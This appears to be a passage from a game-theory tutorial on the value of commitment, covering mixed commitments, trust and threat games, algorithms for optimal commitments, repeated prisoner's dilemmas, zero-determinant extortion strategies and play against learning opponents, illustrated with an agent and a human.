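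If a pure policy is the best commitment and the human has a single best response to it, the two form a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, the agent could gain by shifting a little probability to an action it prefers against that response, without changing what the human does. *On the commitment value* proves this for all non-degenerate games. So if commitment beats every equilibrium in such a game, the best commitment is mixed, although a pure one may still achieve part of the gain, as Down does. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) finds a similar result for a sender who decides what to reveal to a receiver. In almost all cases, the sender benefits from commitment if and only if it benefits from randomising.

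A mixed commitment close to a tie gives the human very little reason to respond as intended. At p = 0.49, the customer loses only 0.02 by ordering small, while the agent loses 2. The agent can widen the customer's margin by accepting a lower payoff. To make the customer prefer the large order by m, the agent has to set p = (1 − m)/2 and gets 3.5 − m/2. Committing to Down gives the widest margin, 1, and a payoff of 3.

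How much margin the agent should leave depends on how often people make mistakes. If the customer orders large with probability q, the agent gets 1.4 + 2q at p = 0.4 and 1 + 2q under Down. So the mixed policy is better unless Down makes the customer more than 20 percentage points more likely to order large. For someone who has trouble reasoning about probabilities, the chance of ordering large could easily differ that much between the two policies.

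### The size of the gain

*On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) measures the benefit of commitment with the value of pure commitment, the value of mixed commitment, and a ratio that compares the two. These measures are modelled on the price of anarchy, a ratio that expresses how much selfish behaviour harms a group. In the order-handling game, pure commitment gives 1.5 times the equilibrium payoff (3/2), and mixed commitment gives 1.75 times the equilibrium payoff (3.5/2), or about 1.17 times as much as pure commitment (3.5/3).

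Ratios allow comparisons between games with different units, but they depend on where zero is on the payoff scale. In Conitzer's version of the game, where the agent gets 1 less in every outcome, the same three ratios are 2, 2.5 and 1.25, although both parties' incentives are the same. In matching pennies, the equilibrium payoff is 0, so the first two ratios are undefined.

Taking the difference, as in the delivery game, avoids this problem. In both versions of the game, the power to commit to careful handling is worth up to 1 to the software, and the power to commit to a probability is worth up to 1.5. If the software can already commit to careful handling, being able to commit to a probability adds at most 0.5, minus any payoff it gives up to convince customers that the probability is real.

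## Deterministic games played move by move

A human can do a task alone or trust an agent with it. If the human does it alone, each gets a payoff of 1. If the human trusts the agent, the agent can share the proceeds or keep them. Nothing in the game is random, and each side sees every earlier move.

| What happens | Agent gets | Human gets |
|---|---|---|
| No trust | 1 | 1 |
| Trust, then share | 2 | 2 |
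| Trust, then keep | 3 | 0 |

Backward induction starts with the agent's move. Once the human has trusted it, the agent gets 3 by keeping and 2 by sharing, so it keeps. The human foresees this and does the task alone, getting 1 instead of 0, and the agent also gets 1. If the agent commits in advance to sharing, the human trusts it and the agent gets 2.

The agent can do even better by committing to share with probability p. The human then gets 2p on average by trusting, so they trust if p is above ½. When the human trusts, the agent gets 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p on average. Its best commitment is p = ½, which gives it 2.5 if the human, who is now indifferent, trusts. Committing to p = 0.51 removes the tie and gives the agent 2.49. An agent that can make only pure commitments gets 0.5 less than the best mixed commitment would give it, even though the game contains no chance.

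Without commitment, the agent would gain nothing from a mixed policy here, because when each side sees every earlier move, some single action is always at least as good as any mixture at the moment of choosing. Mixing helps only by influencing the human's earlier decision. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) gives another example, in which the best pure commitment gives the agent a payoff of 2 and the best mixed commitment gives it 2.8.

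At p = ½ the human gets 1 on average, which is no more than they would get by refusing to trust. Mixing also reduces the players' combined reward from 4 to 3.5, because sharing produces 4 and keeping produces 3. In the order-handling game, mixing only moved reward from the customer to the software.

### Promises and threats

Backward induction selects policies that form a subgame perfect equilibrium, which *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) defines as a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. A commitment frees the agent from this requirement, letting it make promises and threats that it would not want to carry out when the time came.

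In the trust game, the agent makes a promise, and keeping it lowers the agent's payoff by 1. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example of a threat. One player has a coin worth 1 and can keep it or hand it over. The other player can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without a commitment, the threat is not credible, so the first player keeps the coin. If the second player has committed to triggering annihilation unless it gets the coin, the first player hands it over.

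An agent loses something by keeping a promise that worked or by carrying out a threat that failed. Suppose annihilation is worth −100 to each side, and a human keeps the coin by mistake one time in twenty. An agent committed to always retaliating then averages 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05, far worse than the 0 it would get without committing.

Retaliating with a small probability q reduces this loss. A human who keeps the coin gets (1 − q) − 100q = 1 − 101q on average, which is negative if q is above about 1%. At q = 2% the human still does best to hand the coin over, and the agent averages 0.95 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85 with the same rate of mistakes. Mixing therefore makes a threat safer for the agent, whereas with a promise it reduces how much the agent gives up on average to keep it.

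A player that removes one of its own options can achieve the same effect as a threat. In a Cold War example from Harvard's lecture notes *Extensive-Form Games* (2026), the USSR raises its payoff from 1 to 2 by removing its option to compromise if the US responds.

A mild threat can also bring a large gain. In a game from *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013), the human can end the game at once, which gives both sides 0.99 (with Letchford's small quantity ε set to 0.01). Otherwise the agent chooses either 0.01 for itself and 1 for the human, or 0 for itself and 0.49 for the human. Without a commitment, the agent would choose the first option, so the human lets it choose. If the agent commits to the second, the human ends the game and the agent gets 0.99. Carrying out the threat would lower the agent's payoff by only 0.01, and giving in lowers the human's by the same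 amount.

Letchford uses this game to prove that the ratio between the payoffs with and without commitment has no upper limit. He uses a more extreme trust game to prove the same about the ratio between the payoffs from mixed and pure commitment. In that game, the human gets 0.49 by not trusting. If the human trusts, sharing gives the agent 0.02 and the human 0.99, while keeping gives the agent 1 and the human nothing. The agent gets 0.02 if it commits to sharing. If it commits to sharing half the time, it gets 0.51 on average, and the human still trusts because trusting gives the human an average of 0.495.

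### When commitment adds nothing

Suppose every outcome gives the agent and the human equal payoffs. Whoever moves last picks the highest payoff still available. Whoever moves just before that picks the branch that leads to the highest payoff, and so on back to the start. Backward induction therefore reaches the best outcome in the game, so no commitment can improve the payoff.

Landis and Schwartzbach note that commitments have no effect if all players most prefer the same outcome and the game already leads there without commitments. The two sides can rank the other outcomes differently. If each side sees every move and the same outcome is strictly the best for both, the game will lead there, because at each decision on the way, the player whose turn it is can get their favourite outcome by continuing towards it.

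This does not apply to the two-button robot from the opening section. It gains from committing even if it wants only what the human wants, because it doesn't know which task the human wants done.

Commitment also adds nothing in two-player zero-sum games where each side sees every move, and here the agent doesn't need a mixed policy. Backward induction gives the agent a payoff v(s) from each position s onwards.

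1. When it is the human's turn, the human can move to the position with the lowest v. By definition, this is the same as v at the current position.
2. When it is the agent's turn, no move leads to a higher v than the current one, since v(s) is already the maximum over the agent's moves.
3. So if the human plays this way, v never rises. The agent ends with at most v(s₀), where s₀ is the start, whatever policy it has committed to. Since this holds for every outcome that can occur, it also holds for the average under a mixed policy.
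4. The human's best response leaves the agent with no more than that. By committing to its backward-induction policy, the agent is sure of v(s₀), so the best commitment is worth exactly as much as no commitment.

Matching pennies shows why it matters that moves are visible. If the players take turns, whoever moves second wins. An agent that moves second gets 1, the maximum, without committing in advance. An agent that moves first loses 1 even if it commits to choosing at random, because the human sees which side it chose before replying. If both move simultaneously, the same random choice lets the agent break even.

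### Who moves first

Suppose the order of moves in the trust game is reversed, so that the agent irrevocably chooses to share or keep and the human sees this choice before deciding whether to trust. If the agent chooses to share, the human trusts it and it gets 2. If it chooses to keep, the human refuses and it gets 1. The agent therefore shares without any commitment, and being able to commit in advance does not increase its payoff. Sharing with probability ½ would give it only 1.5 on average, because the human would see the result of the draw, as with the public coin toss in the order-handling game.

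Landis and Schwartzbach observe that a player gains nothing by committing if they commit last and their only decision is the opening move, because choosing a commitment is then the same as choosing the move. This applies to the human in the original trust game, where committing to trust the agent is no different from trusting it.

In a game with one move each, an agent that can commit does at least as well moving second as moving first. It can get the same result as moving first by committing to one action whatever the human does. It can also do better by making its action depend on the human's, as the delivery software's conditional rule does, or by leaving its action to a later random draw. In the trust game, the agent gets 2.5 with its best commitment but only 2 by moving first.

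If both sides can commit, the order of the commitments matters too. Suppose the human first makes a binding declaration to trust only an agent that has committed to share every time. The agent then gets 2 if it makes that commitment and 1 if it doesn't, so it commits. The human gets 2 instead of 1, and the agent loses the extra 0.5 it could have gained by mixing.

Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate such contests with the letters of last resort, in which an incoming British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. A letter ordering retaliation deters an enemy who knows its contents. But if the enemy has already ordered its own submarines to attack in response to such a letter, writing one triggers the attack.

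Their main concern is smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that run automatically and that others can read. They compared two published schemes for holding a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In one, the seller could use a smart contract to force the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that had arrived, and so lose a deposit. In the other, no such commitment could change the outcome.

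### Finding the best policy in a larger game

In a longer game the agent may have thousands of decisions, and a policy has to cover all of them. Letchford and Conitzer (2010), in *Computing optimal strategies to commit to in extensive-form games*, studied when a computer can find the best one quickly. Their method for pure policies, which Letchford describes in full, works backwards through the game tree. At each point it records every final outcome that the agent could bring about from there by a suitable commitment:

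1. At the end of the game, there is only the outcome itself.
2. Where the agent moves, it can bring about anything that it could bring about after any of its moves.
3. Where the human moves, an outcome stays on the list only if the human would accept it. For each of the human's other moves, the method finds the worst outcome for the human that the agent could commit to. The human must get at least as much from the outcome on the list as from each of these punishments.
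4. At the start of the game, the agent picks its favourite outcome from the list. Its policy is to steer towards that outcome and to punish any departure from it.

In the trust game, the agent can bring about "share" or "keep" once the human has trusted it. The method eliminates "keep" at the human's move, because the human would get 0 and can get 1 by refusing. "Share" is the best remaining outcome for the agent. For mixed policies, the method also records the averages between outcomes. Mixtures of "share" and "keep" form a line from 2 for each side to 3 for the agent and 0 for the human. Only the part of the line where the human gets at least 1 remains, and the agent gets 2.5 at the point where the human gets exactly 1.

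For pure policies, the running time grows roughly with the number of decision points times the number of outcomes. For mixed policies in two-player games, it grows with the number of decision points times the square of the number of outcomes. Some changes to the game make the problem NP-hard:

| Kind of game | Best pure policy | Best mixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, two players | fast | fast |
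| Tree, three or more players | fast | NP-hard |
| Several routes to one position, two players | fast | NP-hard |
| Several routes to one position, three or more players | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Tree with hidden moves | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Tree with chance moves | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The rows on several routes concern an agent that must act the same way in a position regardless of how the game reached it. The row on hidden moves is about game trees in general. A single simultaneous move, like the one in the order-handling game, remains easy to solve by linear programming.

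Chance moves make the problem hard because the human's decision can depend on an average over many branches, so the agent can no longer plan for each branch separately. Letchford proves this with the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Suppose a human can either leave and lose 7 or enter a lottery over three equally likely situations. In each situation, the agent can extract a concession by threatening to impose an equal loss if the human refuses. The human would lose 9, 12 and 15 from the three concessions, and the agent would gain 12, 15 and 18. Because each situation has a one-in-three chance, the human's expected losses are 3, 4 and 5, and the agent's expected gains are 4, 5 and 6.

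The human enters only if the average cost is at most 7 (breaking ties in the agent's favour). The agent does best by committing to the first two threats, for a gain of 9. Adding the third, or swapping it in for either of the others, would raise the average cost above 7 and keep the human out. With three situations there are only eight combinations of threats to compare, but with fifty there are about a quadrillion.

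An agent that can accept slightly less than the best commitment can avoid this difficulty. In *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues give a method for two-player game trees with chance moves that finds a commitment as close to the best as the user likes. Its running time grows only moderately with the required precision and the size of the game.

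They also found that the exact problem becomes fast to solve if the agent can send the human signals during play and tie its later actions to them. Signals can also raise the agent's payoff. In one of their examples, the human can leave at the start with 2 or continue to a second choice. Without signals, the agent can make the second stage give it 1 and the human 3, or give it 2 and the human 1. The human would leave rather than accept 1. With signals, the agent can commit to choosing between these outcomes at random after the human continues, and to telling the human which it chose. The human then expects 2 and is willing to continue, and the agent averages 1.5 instead of 1.

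### A proposer with hidden options

Chance and hidden information also change who benefits from commitment. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) analyse a game in which a proposer privately sees several possible policies and offers one to a responder, who accepts or rejects it. In their main example, each policy gives the proposer a random amount x, with an average of 1, and the responder 2 − x. If the responder rejects the policy, both get 0. About 86% of policies would benefit both sides.

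If the responder can never evaluate a proposal, the proposer always proposes the policy with the highest x. With three policies, the highest x averages 1 + ½ + ⅓ ≈ 1.83, which leaves the responder about 0.17, so she accepts. With four, it averages about 2.08, which leaves her with a loss, so she rejects everything.

Now suppose there are eight policies, and the responder has a one in four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal. If she always accepted proposals she couldn't evaluate, the proposer would exploit her too often. But the proposer would have no reason to offer anything harmful if she always rejected them, so she would then do better to accept. In equilibrium she accepts only about 17% of the proposals she can't evaluate. The two sides agree about a third of the time, although the proposer offers a policy that benefits both about 84% of the time.

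| | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium without commitment | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Proposer commits to offering only policies that benefit both | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| A random draw picks the policy | 0.90 | 1.03 |

As in the trust game, the proposer loses by being free to exploit the responder, and committing not to helps both. Ali and colleagues prove that the proposer gains from being able to commit exactly when the responder would otherwise reject some of the proposals she can't evaluate. Committing to offer harmful policies slightly less often is then enough to make her accept all the proposals she can't evaluate. If every policy is available and the responder can rarely evaluate proposals, the best commitment still includes some harmful policies, but few enough that she is willing to accept. The agent in the trust game does the same when it keeps the proceeds half the time.

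Because the responder moves second, she also gains from being able to commit in these cases, unlike the human in the trust game. She can commit to rejecting slightly more of the proposals she can't evaluate. This barely lowers her payoff directly, since she was indifferent between accepting and rejecting them, and it makes the proposer offer harmful policies less often. In some examples the proposer ends up better off too.

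These results come from a model, and the proposer's commitment may be hard to make in practice. A responder who can't evaluate a proposal also can't tell whether it keeps the promise to offer only policies that benefit both. That promise raises the proposer's payoff by 0.89. Letting a random draw pick the policy raises it by only 0.32, but an outsider could probably check a draw more easily.

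## Repeated games: choosing the policy to commit to

An agent and a human write a report together every week, each writing half. Each can do their half properly (cooperate) or skimp on it (defect), and neither sees what the other has done until the week is over.

| | Human cooperates | Human defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | agent 3, human 3 | agent 0, human 5 |
| Agent defects | agent 5, human 0 | agent 1, human 1 |

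This is the prisoner's dilemma. In a single week each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. Commitment doesn't help, because if the agent binds itself to cooperate with probability c, the human still defects and the agent gets 1 − c. Its best commitment is to defect for certain.

Over many weeks the agent has more to offer, because its policy can make this week's action depend on what the human did earlier.

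### Trigger policies and the folk theorem

Under a policy known as grim trigger, the agent cooperates until the human defects once, and then defects for ever. Let γ be the human's discount factor. A human who always cooperates gets 3/(1 − γ). A human who defects gets 5 this week and then 1 in every later week, because defecting is the best reply to an agent that always defects. So the human cooperates if

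3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, or γ ≥ ½.

If the agent's discount factor is also at least ½, grim trigger on both sides is an equilibrium, and the agent gets 3 a week without any commitment. But "always defect" on both sides is also an equilibrium, and it gives the agent only 1 a week. Committing to grim trigger rules out this second equilibrium. It also makes the agent's own discount factor irrelevant, because the agent can no longer deviate from grim trigger.

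Grim trigger is harsh on a human who slips once, and a shorter punishment can be enough to deter defection. The human gains 2 by defecting and loses 2 in each week of punishment. With γ = 0.9, the discounted loss is 1.8 for one week of punishment and 3.42 for two, so two weeks are enough. Tit for tat, in which the agent copies the human's previous action, deters defection only if γ is at least ⅔. A less patient human would do better by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which is worth 5/(1 − γ²).

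Mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes that patient players can sustain. The folk theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published it, describes the full range. If some pattern of play would produce a pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than they can secure on their own, then some equilibrium also produces that pair when both players are patient enough. In the dilemma, each player can secure 1 by always defecting, so the agent's average in equilibrium can be almost anything from 1 to 13/3. The theorem does not predict which. An agent that can commit can choose, and one that can't may still gain some of this control by building a reputation.

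### The best commitment against a patient human

Suppose the human cares only about their average payoff over a very long series of weeks. They can always get 1, so the agent has to leave them at least that much. To find the most that the agent can get, add two thirds of the human's payoff to the agent's in each of the four cases:

- Both cooperate: 3 + 2 = 5.
- The agent defects and the human cooperates: 5 + 0 = 5.
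- The agent cooperates and the human defects: 0 + 10/3 ≈ 3.33.
- Both defect: 1 + 2/3 ≈ 1.67.

The agent's payoff plus two-thirds of the human's is never above 5. Since the human averages at least 1, the agent averages at most 5 − 2/3 = 13/3, or about 4.33. It reaches this average if the human always cooperates and the agent defects in two weeks out of three, which gives the agent (5 + 5 + 3)/3 = 13/3 and the human (0 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2022) obtains the same result with a linear programme whose variables are the shares of the four cases.

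The agent enforces the pattern with a trigger strategy, defecting forever if the human ever defects. The human does no better under this commitment than under permanent mutual defection, so they are indifferent between going along and refusing. Together, the two sides get 5.33 a week, compared with 6 under mutual cooperation. The agent can make going along the better choice for the human by cooperating in 34% of weeks, which gives the human 1.02 a week and the agent 4.32.

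A human who discounts the future needs better terms. At the start of the cycle "defect, defect, cooperate" they face payoffs of 0, 0 and 3. Because the 3 comes last, they value this below a steady 1 at any γ less than 1. Suppose instead that the agent cooperates with probability c every week for as long as the human has never defected. Defecting brings the human 5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c this week and 1 a week afterwards, so they cooperate if

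3c ≥ (1 − γ)(1 + 4c) + γ, which simplifies to c ≥ 1/(4γ − 1).

The agent then averages 5 − 2c.

| Human's discount factor | How often the agent must cooperate | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | no probability is enough | 1 |
| 0.5 | always | 3 |
| 0.6 | 71% | 3.57 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 38% | 4.23 |
| close to 1 | 33% | 4.33 |

Repetition doesn't always raise the agent's best payoff. In the trust game of the previous section, the best mixed commitment was to share half the time, for an average of 2.5, and a similar calculation shows that 2.5 is also the limit when the game repeats. But repetition lets the agent get 2.5, or very nearly, without randomizing, by sharing in slightly more than half of the weeks on a fixed timetable. A human can check a timetable against the record far more easily than a probability.

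### When both sides know the last week

Suppose the collaboration lasts exactly ten weeks. Without commitment, both sides defect in week 10, because nothing comes after it, and by backward induction they defect in every earlier week too. The agent gets 10 in total.

If the agent commits to grim trigger, the human cooperates for nine weeks and defects in the tenth, for a total of 3 × 9 + 5 = 32. If they first defected in an earlier week t, they would get 12 + 2t, which is at most 30. The agent gets 27. It cooperates in the last week even though the human defects, which an agent without a commitment would never do. The human cooperates until then to get 3 in each of the first nine weeks and 5 in the last.

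Collina and colleagues show that the agent can do better by defecting in the first half and cooperating in the second, again with permanent defection as the punishment. Over ten weeks, the agent then gets 37 and the human 17. If the agent instead defects for the first seven weeks, it gets 41 and the human gets 11, still more than the 10 the human would get from defecting throughout. If the agent defected for eight weeks, the human would get only 8 by going along and so would defect from the start.

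The order of the weeks matters because, if the agent cooperated first and defected later, the human would enjoy the good weeks and then defect, with no more good weeks to lose. Collina and colleagues therefore arrange the weeks from worst to best for the human, and finish with at least one week in which the human gets the highest payoff in the game. Their method works for every two-player game but isn't optimized for any particular one. For eleven weeks of the dilemma, it prescribes six weeks of defection by the agent, three of mutual cooperation and two in which the agent cooperates and lets the human defect. The agent earns 39 in total, or about 3.5 a week. The shortfall from 13/3 a week shrinks in proportion to the length of the game.

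If nobody knows which week will be the last, cooperation can survive without a commitment. A 10% chance each week that the collaboration ends affects the calculation the same way as a discount factor of 0.9.

### Policies as machines

A policy for an endless game has to fit into a finite program. Grim trigger does, because it needs only two states, "cooperating" and "punishing", and a rule for moving from one to the other. The cycle of two defections and one cooperation needs four states, one for each step and one for punishment. Computer scientists call a policy written this way an automaton.

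Zuo and Tang (2015), in *Optimal Machine Strategies to Commit to in Two-Person Repeated Games*, studied which machine an agent should commit to when the human's policy is also a machine. They allow infinitely many states, which a machine needs, for instance, to count every past defection. Their linear programme maximises the agent's average payoff while leaving the human at least what they can secure alone. They solve it in two ways, by randomising or by enumerating a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all possible payoff pairs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the hull's corners are (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1), with the agent's payoff first. The best commitment yields the point on the edge from (5, 0) to (3, 3) where the human gets exactly 1.

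If the agent's machine can record more history than the human's, the agent can work out the human's machine by brute force and then exploit it.

The human must be able to find the best response to whatever the agent commits to. Collina and colleagues prove that this can be NP-hard even if the agent's policy runs quickly. The best response to the policies they propose is easy to compute, because the human only has to follow the timetable. They also prove that with three players, finding even a near-optimal commitment is NP-hard.

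### Extortion with one week of memory

In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found policies for the repeated dilemma that look back only one week and yet fix a relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. They named them zero-determinant strategies after a determinant that is zero in their proof. With an extortionate one, the agent enforces

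agent's average − 1 = χ × (human's average − 1)

The agent chooses χ, the extortion factor. With χ = 3, the agent gains three times as much as the human over the payoff from mutual defection. One set of probabilities that achieves this is:

| What happened last week | Probability that the agent cooperates | Probability minus last action, × 26 | (agent's payoff − 1) − 3 × (human's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
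| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4 | −4 |
| Agent cooperated, human defected | 1/2 | −13 | −13 |
| Agent defected, human cooperated | 7/26 | +7 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column measures how much more or less likely the agent is to cooperate than it was the week before, counting its last action as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected. These changes must average zero in the long run, because the share of weeks in which the agent cooperates can't keep rising or falling. The last column is identical to the third, so its average must also be zero, which is the extortion formula with χ = 3.

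Since the two payoffs rise together, a human can only maximise their own by maximising the agent's, which they do by always cooperating. Both sides then cooperate in 7 weeks out of 11, and the agent exploits the human in the other 4. The agent averages 41/11 ≈ 3.73 and the human 21/11 ≈ 1.91. For a general χ the agent averages 1 + 10χ/(3χ + 2), which is 3 at χ = 1, about 4.13 at χ = 10, and approaches 13/3 as χ grows. Extortion therefore never beats the best commitment, but it comes close, needs very little memory, and lets the agent return to cooperating after the human has defected.

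A human cannot escape the agent's policy by remembering more past rounds. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) recounts that Press and Dyson concluded that the player with the shortest memory sets the rules. It also proves that in an infinitely repeated two-player game, the human always has a pure best response, even if the agent randomises.

The human can refuse to cooperate until the agent offers better terms. While they defect, both get 1, and an agent that was free to change its policy would benefit from giving in. Extortion therefore yields the calculated payoffs only if the agent can't back down and the human accepts an unequal split for the sake of their own payoff. Experimenters have tested whether real people accept such a split.

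An agent can also use an equalizer, a zero-determinant policy that fixes the human's average payoff whatever they do. If the agent cooperates with probabilities ⅔, 0, ⅔ and ⅓ after the four cases in the order above, the human averages exactly 2. This is risky for the agent because the human has no reason to prefer one action over another. The agent averages 3.67 if the human always cooperates, but only 0.75 if they always defect, which is less than it could guarantee itself. *Equalizer zero-determinant strategy in discounted repeated Stackelberg asymmetric game* (2023) studies equalizers as a substitute for the best commitment, which is usually harder to compute.

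Discounting leaves fewer policies to choose from, because the early weeks then carry too much weight for later weeks to average out. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) works out the lowest discount factor at which a player can enforce extortionate, generous, equalizer and fair policies, in the dilemma and in several other games. It also finds that, for one broad class of payoff relations, the player needs to remember only the opponent's last move.

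### Carrying a promise instead of the whole history

The best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far. The weekly dilemma has four possible outcomes each week, so after 20 weeks there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible histories. The agent can avoid listing them by tracking one number, the value it has promised the human from now on.

Take a human with γ = 0.9 and express the promise as an average per week, with later weeks discounted. If the human gets u this week, the rest of the promise becomes

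new promise = (old promise − 0.1u)/0.9

The promise rises after a week in which the human gets nothing and falls after a week in which they get 3. If the human defects, the agent resets the promise to 1.

The promise also determines what the agent can ask for. In a week when the agent defects, a human who defects too gets 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, so they will cooperate only if the promise is at least 1. In a week when the agent cooperates, defecting would bring them 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so the promise has to be at least 1.4. The agent therefore cooperates when the promise has reached 1.4 and defects otherwise:

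| Week | Promise at the start of the week | Agent | Human gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | defects | 0 |
| 2 | 1.11 | defects | 0 |
| 3 | 1.23 | defects | 0 |
| 4 | 1.37 | defects | 0 |
| 5 | 1.52 | cooperates | 3 |
| 6 | 1.36 | defects | 0 |
| 7 | 1.51 | cooperates | 3 |
| 8 | 1.35 | defects | 0 |

In every week of this pattern, the agent's payoff plus two thirds of the human's is 5. If the agent has the same discount factor as the human, its discounted average is therefore 5 − 2/3 = 13/3, the full amount it could get from a perfectly patient human. Cooperating with a fixed probability gave it only 4.23 at this discount factor. The agent gains the difference by taking its good weeks early and compensating the human later, which works only because the human believes the agent will do so.

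This policy also punishes less severely than grim trigger. A human who defects by mistake loses the promise they had built up, but the collaboration then starts again from week 1, so the agent loses nothing by punishing them.

*Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi et al., 2024) applies the idea to an employer who commits to a payment scheme for a far-sighted worker. The employer sees the results of the work but not the worker's actions. Policies that depend only on the current state can't include threats, because the worker may have reached the same state by doing the right thing or the wrong one. Such policies can therefore leave the employer worse off than policies that also depend on the past, and Bollini and colleagues prove that even finding one close to the best of them is NP-hard. If the policy may depend on the past, an algorithm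 can quickly find one close to the best. They also prove that the employer loses nothing by keeping track of only the current state and a promise to the worker.

Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, consider a more general setting in which each side may also have private information when it acts. Their method works backwards like Letchford and Conitzer's for game trees, but at each step it records the pairs of values, one for each side, that the committed party could bring about from that point on. It doesn't need the whole tree written out, as long as both sides learn what happened after each step.

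### Short-sighted humans and humans who hide what they want

A completely short-sighted human (γ = 0) responds only to what the agent will do this week. Threats and promises about later weeks have no effect on them, so the agent can do no better than repeat its best single-round commitment. That commitment is worth 1 a week in the dilemma and 3.5 a week in the order-handling game. The agent gains nothing from remembering past weeks, which makes its problem much simpler.

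Patience helps the agent only if the agent knows the human's payoffs. Collina and colleagues give an example that works like a shop. The agent can charge 1 for an item or give it away, and the human can take it or leave it. If the human values the item at 1, an agent that knows this charges every time and gets 1 per round (assuming the human buys when indifferent). If the human values it at 0.1, they gain 0.1 from each free item and lose 0.9 on each purchase, so the agent can charge only one time in ten and averages 0.1 per round.

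Now suppose the agent doesn't know which kind of human it faces and commits to a policy that learns from the human's purchases. It wants to secure at least a fraction f of what it could get if it knew.

1. Against the human who values the item at 0.1, it must sell at least 0.1f items a week. That human will accept this only if they also get at least nine free items for every purchase, or 0.9f a week.
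2. A human who values the item at 1 can imitate them, and gains at least 0.9f a week by doing so.
3. If this human behaved naturally, the agent would sell them at least f items a week, leaving them at most 1 − f.
4. So imitation pays if 0.9f is more than 1 − f, which is the case for any f above about 0.53.

The agent can't be sure of getting much more than half of what it could get with full knowledge. A short-sighted human would not bother to pretend, so patience benefits the human in this example.

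### Humans who learn from past payoffs

Many people do more of what has worked before, without studying the agent's policy or looking ahead. Researchers often model this by assuming that the human has no regret in the long run. Regret is the amount by which the human's total payoff falls short of what the best single action would have earned, and "no regret" means that this shortfall grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Good learning rules keep regret to roughly the square root of the number of rounds.

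The agent can then fix a mix of actions and wait for the human to discover the best response. In the order-handling game, suppose the customer's regret after 10,000 orders is at most 100. If the agent handles 40% of orders quickly, a small order gives the customer 0.2 less on average than a large one, so they place at most 100/0.2 = 500 small orders, and the agent averages at least 3.3. If it handles 49% of orders quickly, the difference is only 0.02, so the customer might place 5,000 small orders and the agent's average could fall to 2.49. An agent that faces a learner should therefore stay further from the tie than one whose customer can calculate the best response.

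Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan showed in 2019 that in almost all games an agent can secure its single-round commitment value in this way, apart from a loss that vanishes over time. They also showed that an agent can do better against some learners by changing its policy over time. For example, suppose a firm's software sends its van early or late each week, and a customer books a morning slot, an evening slot or an open slot that covers the whole day.

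| | Morning slot | Open slot | Evening slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early van | agent 2, human 0.1 | agent 0, human 0 | agent 0, human −1 |
| Late van | agent 2, human −1 | agent 4, human 0 | agent 0, human 1 |

With a fixed mix, the agent can get at most 2. The customer books the open slot only if the van is late no more than half the time, so the agent averages at most ½ × 4 = 2 from that slot. The agent also gets 2 by always sending the van early, because the customer then books the morning slot.

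Suppose the customer adds up what each slot would have earned them so far and books the one with the highest total. The agent sends the van early for 50 weeks and late for the next 50. After the first 50 weeks, the totals are 5 for the morning slot, 0 for the open slot and −50 for the evening slot. Once the van starts coming late, the morning total drops below zero within about six weeks, and the customer switches to the open slot. The evening slot would now be better every week, but its total stays negative until the end. The agent then gets 4 a week for about 44 weeks. Over the whole period it averages about 2.9 a week, which is about 0.9 more than it would get with one fixed mix.

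The customer could have prevented this by checking their choices slot by slot. In every week they booked the open slot, the evening slot would have brought them 1 more. A learner has no swap regret if they couldn't have gained by replacing one action with another every time they took it. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that an agent can't get more than its single-round commitment value from such a learner in the long run. If the human has only two actions, a learner with no regret also has no swap regret, so changing the policy can't bring a lasting gain in the order-handling game.

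Some learners do have lasting regret. *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023) considers a player who uses Hedge, a rule that gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its past payoffs. In one example, the best changing policy against this player averages about 0.667, while an equilibrium mix would secure the value of the game, 0.6. In another, it averages 0.894, and the value of the game is 0.7. A learner whose regret vanished would hold the opponent to the value of the game, so these gains depend on the learner continuing to overreact to recent results.

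Threats do not work on a learner who judges actions in this way. In the weekly dilemma, defecting would have earned them more in every past week, given what the agent did, so they learn to defect even against grim trigger. An agent that used such a rule itself would also learn to defect and would average about 1, although it could get up to 13/3 from a patient human by committing.

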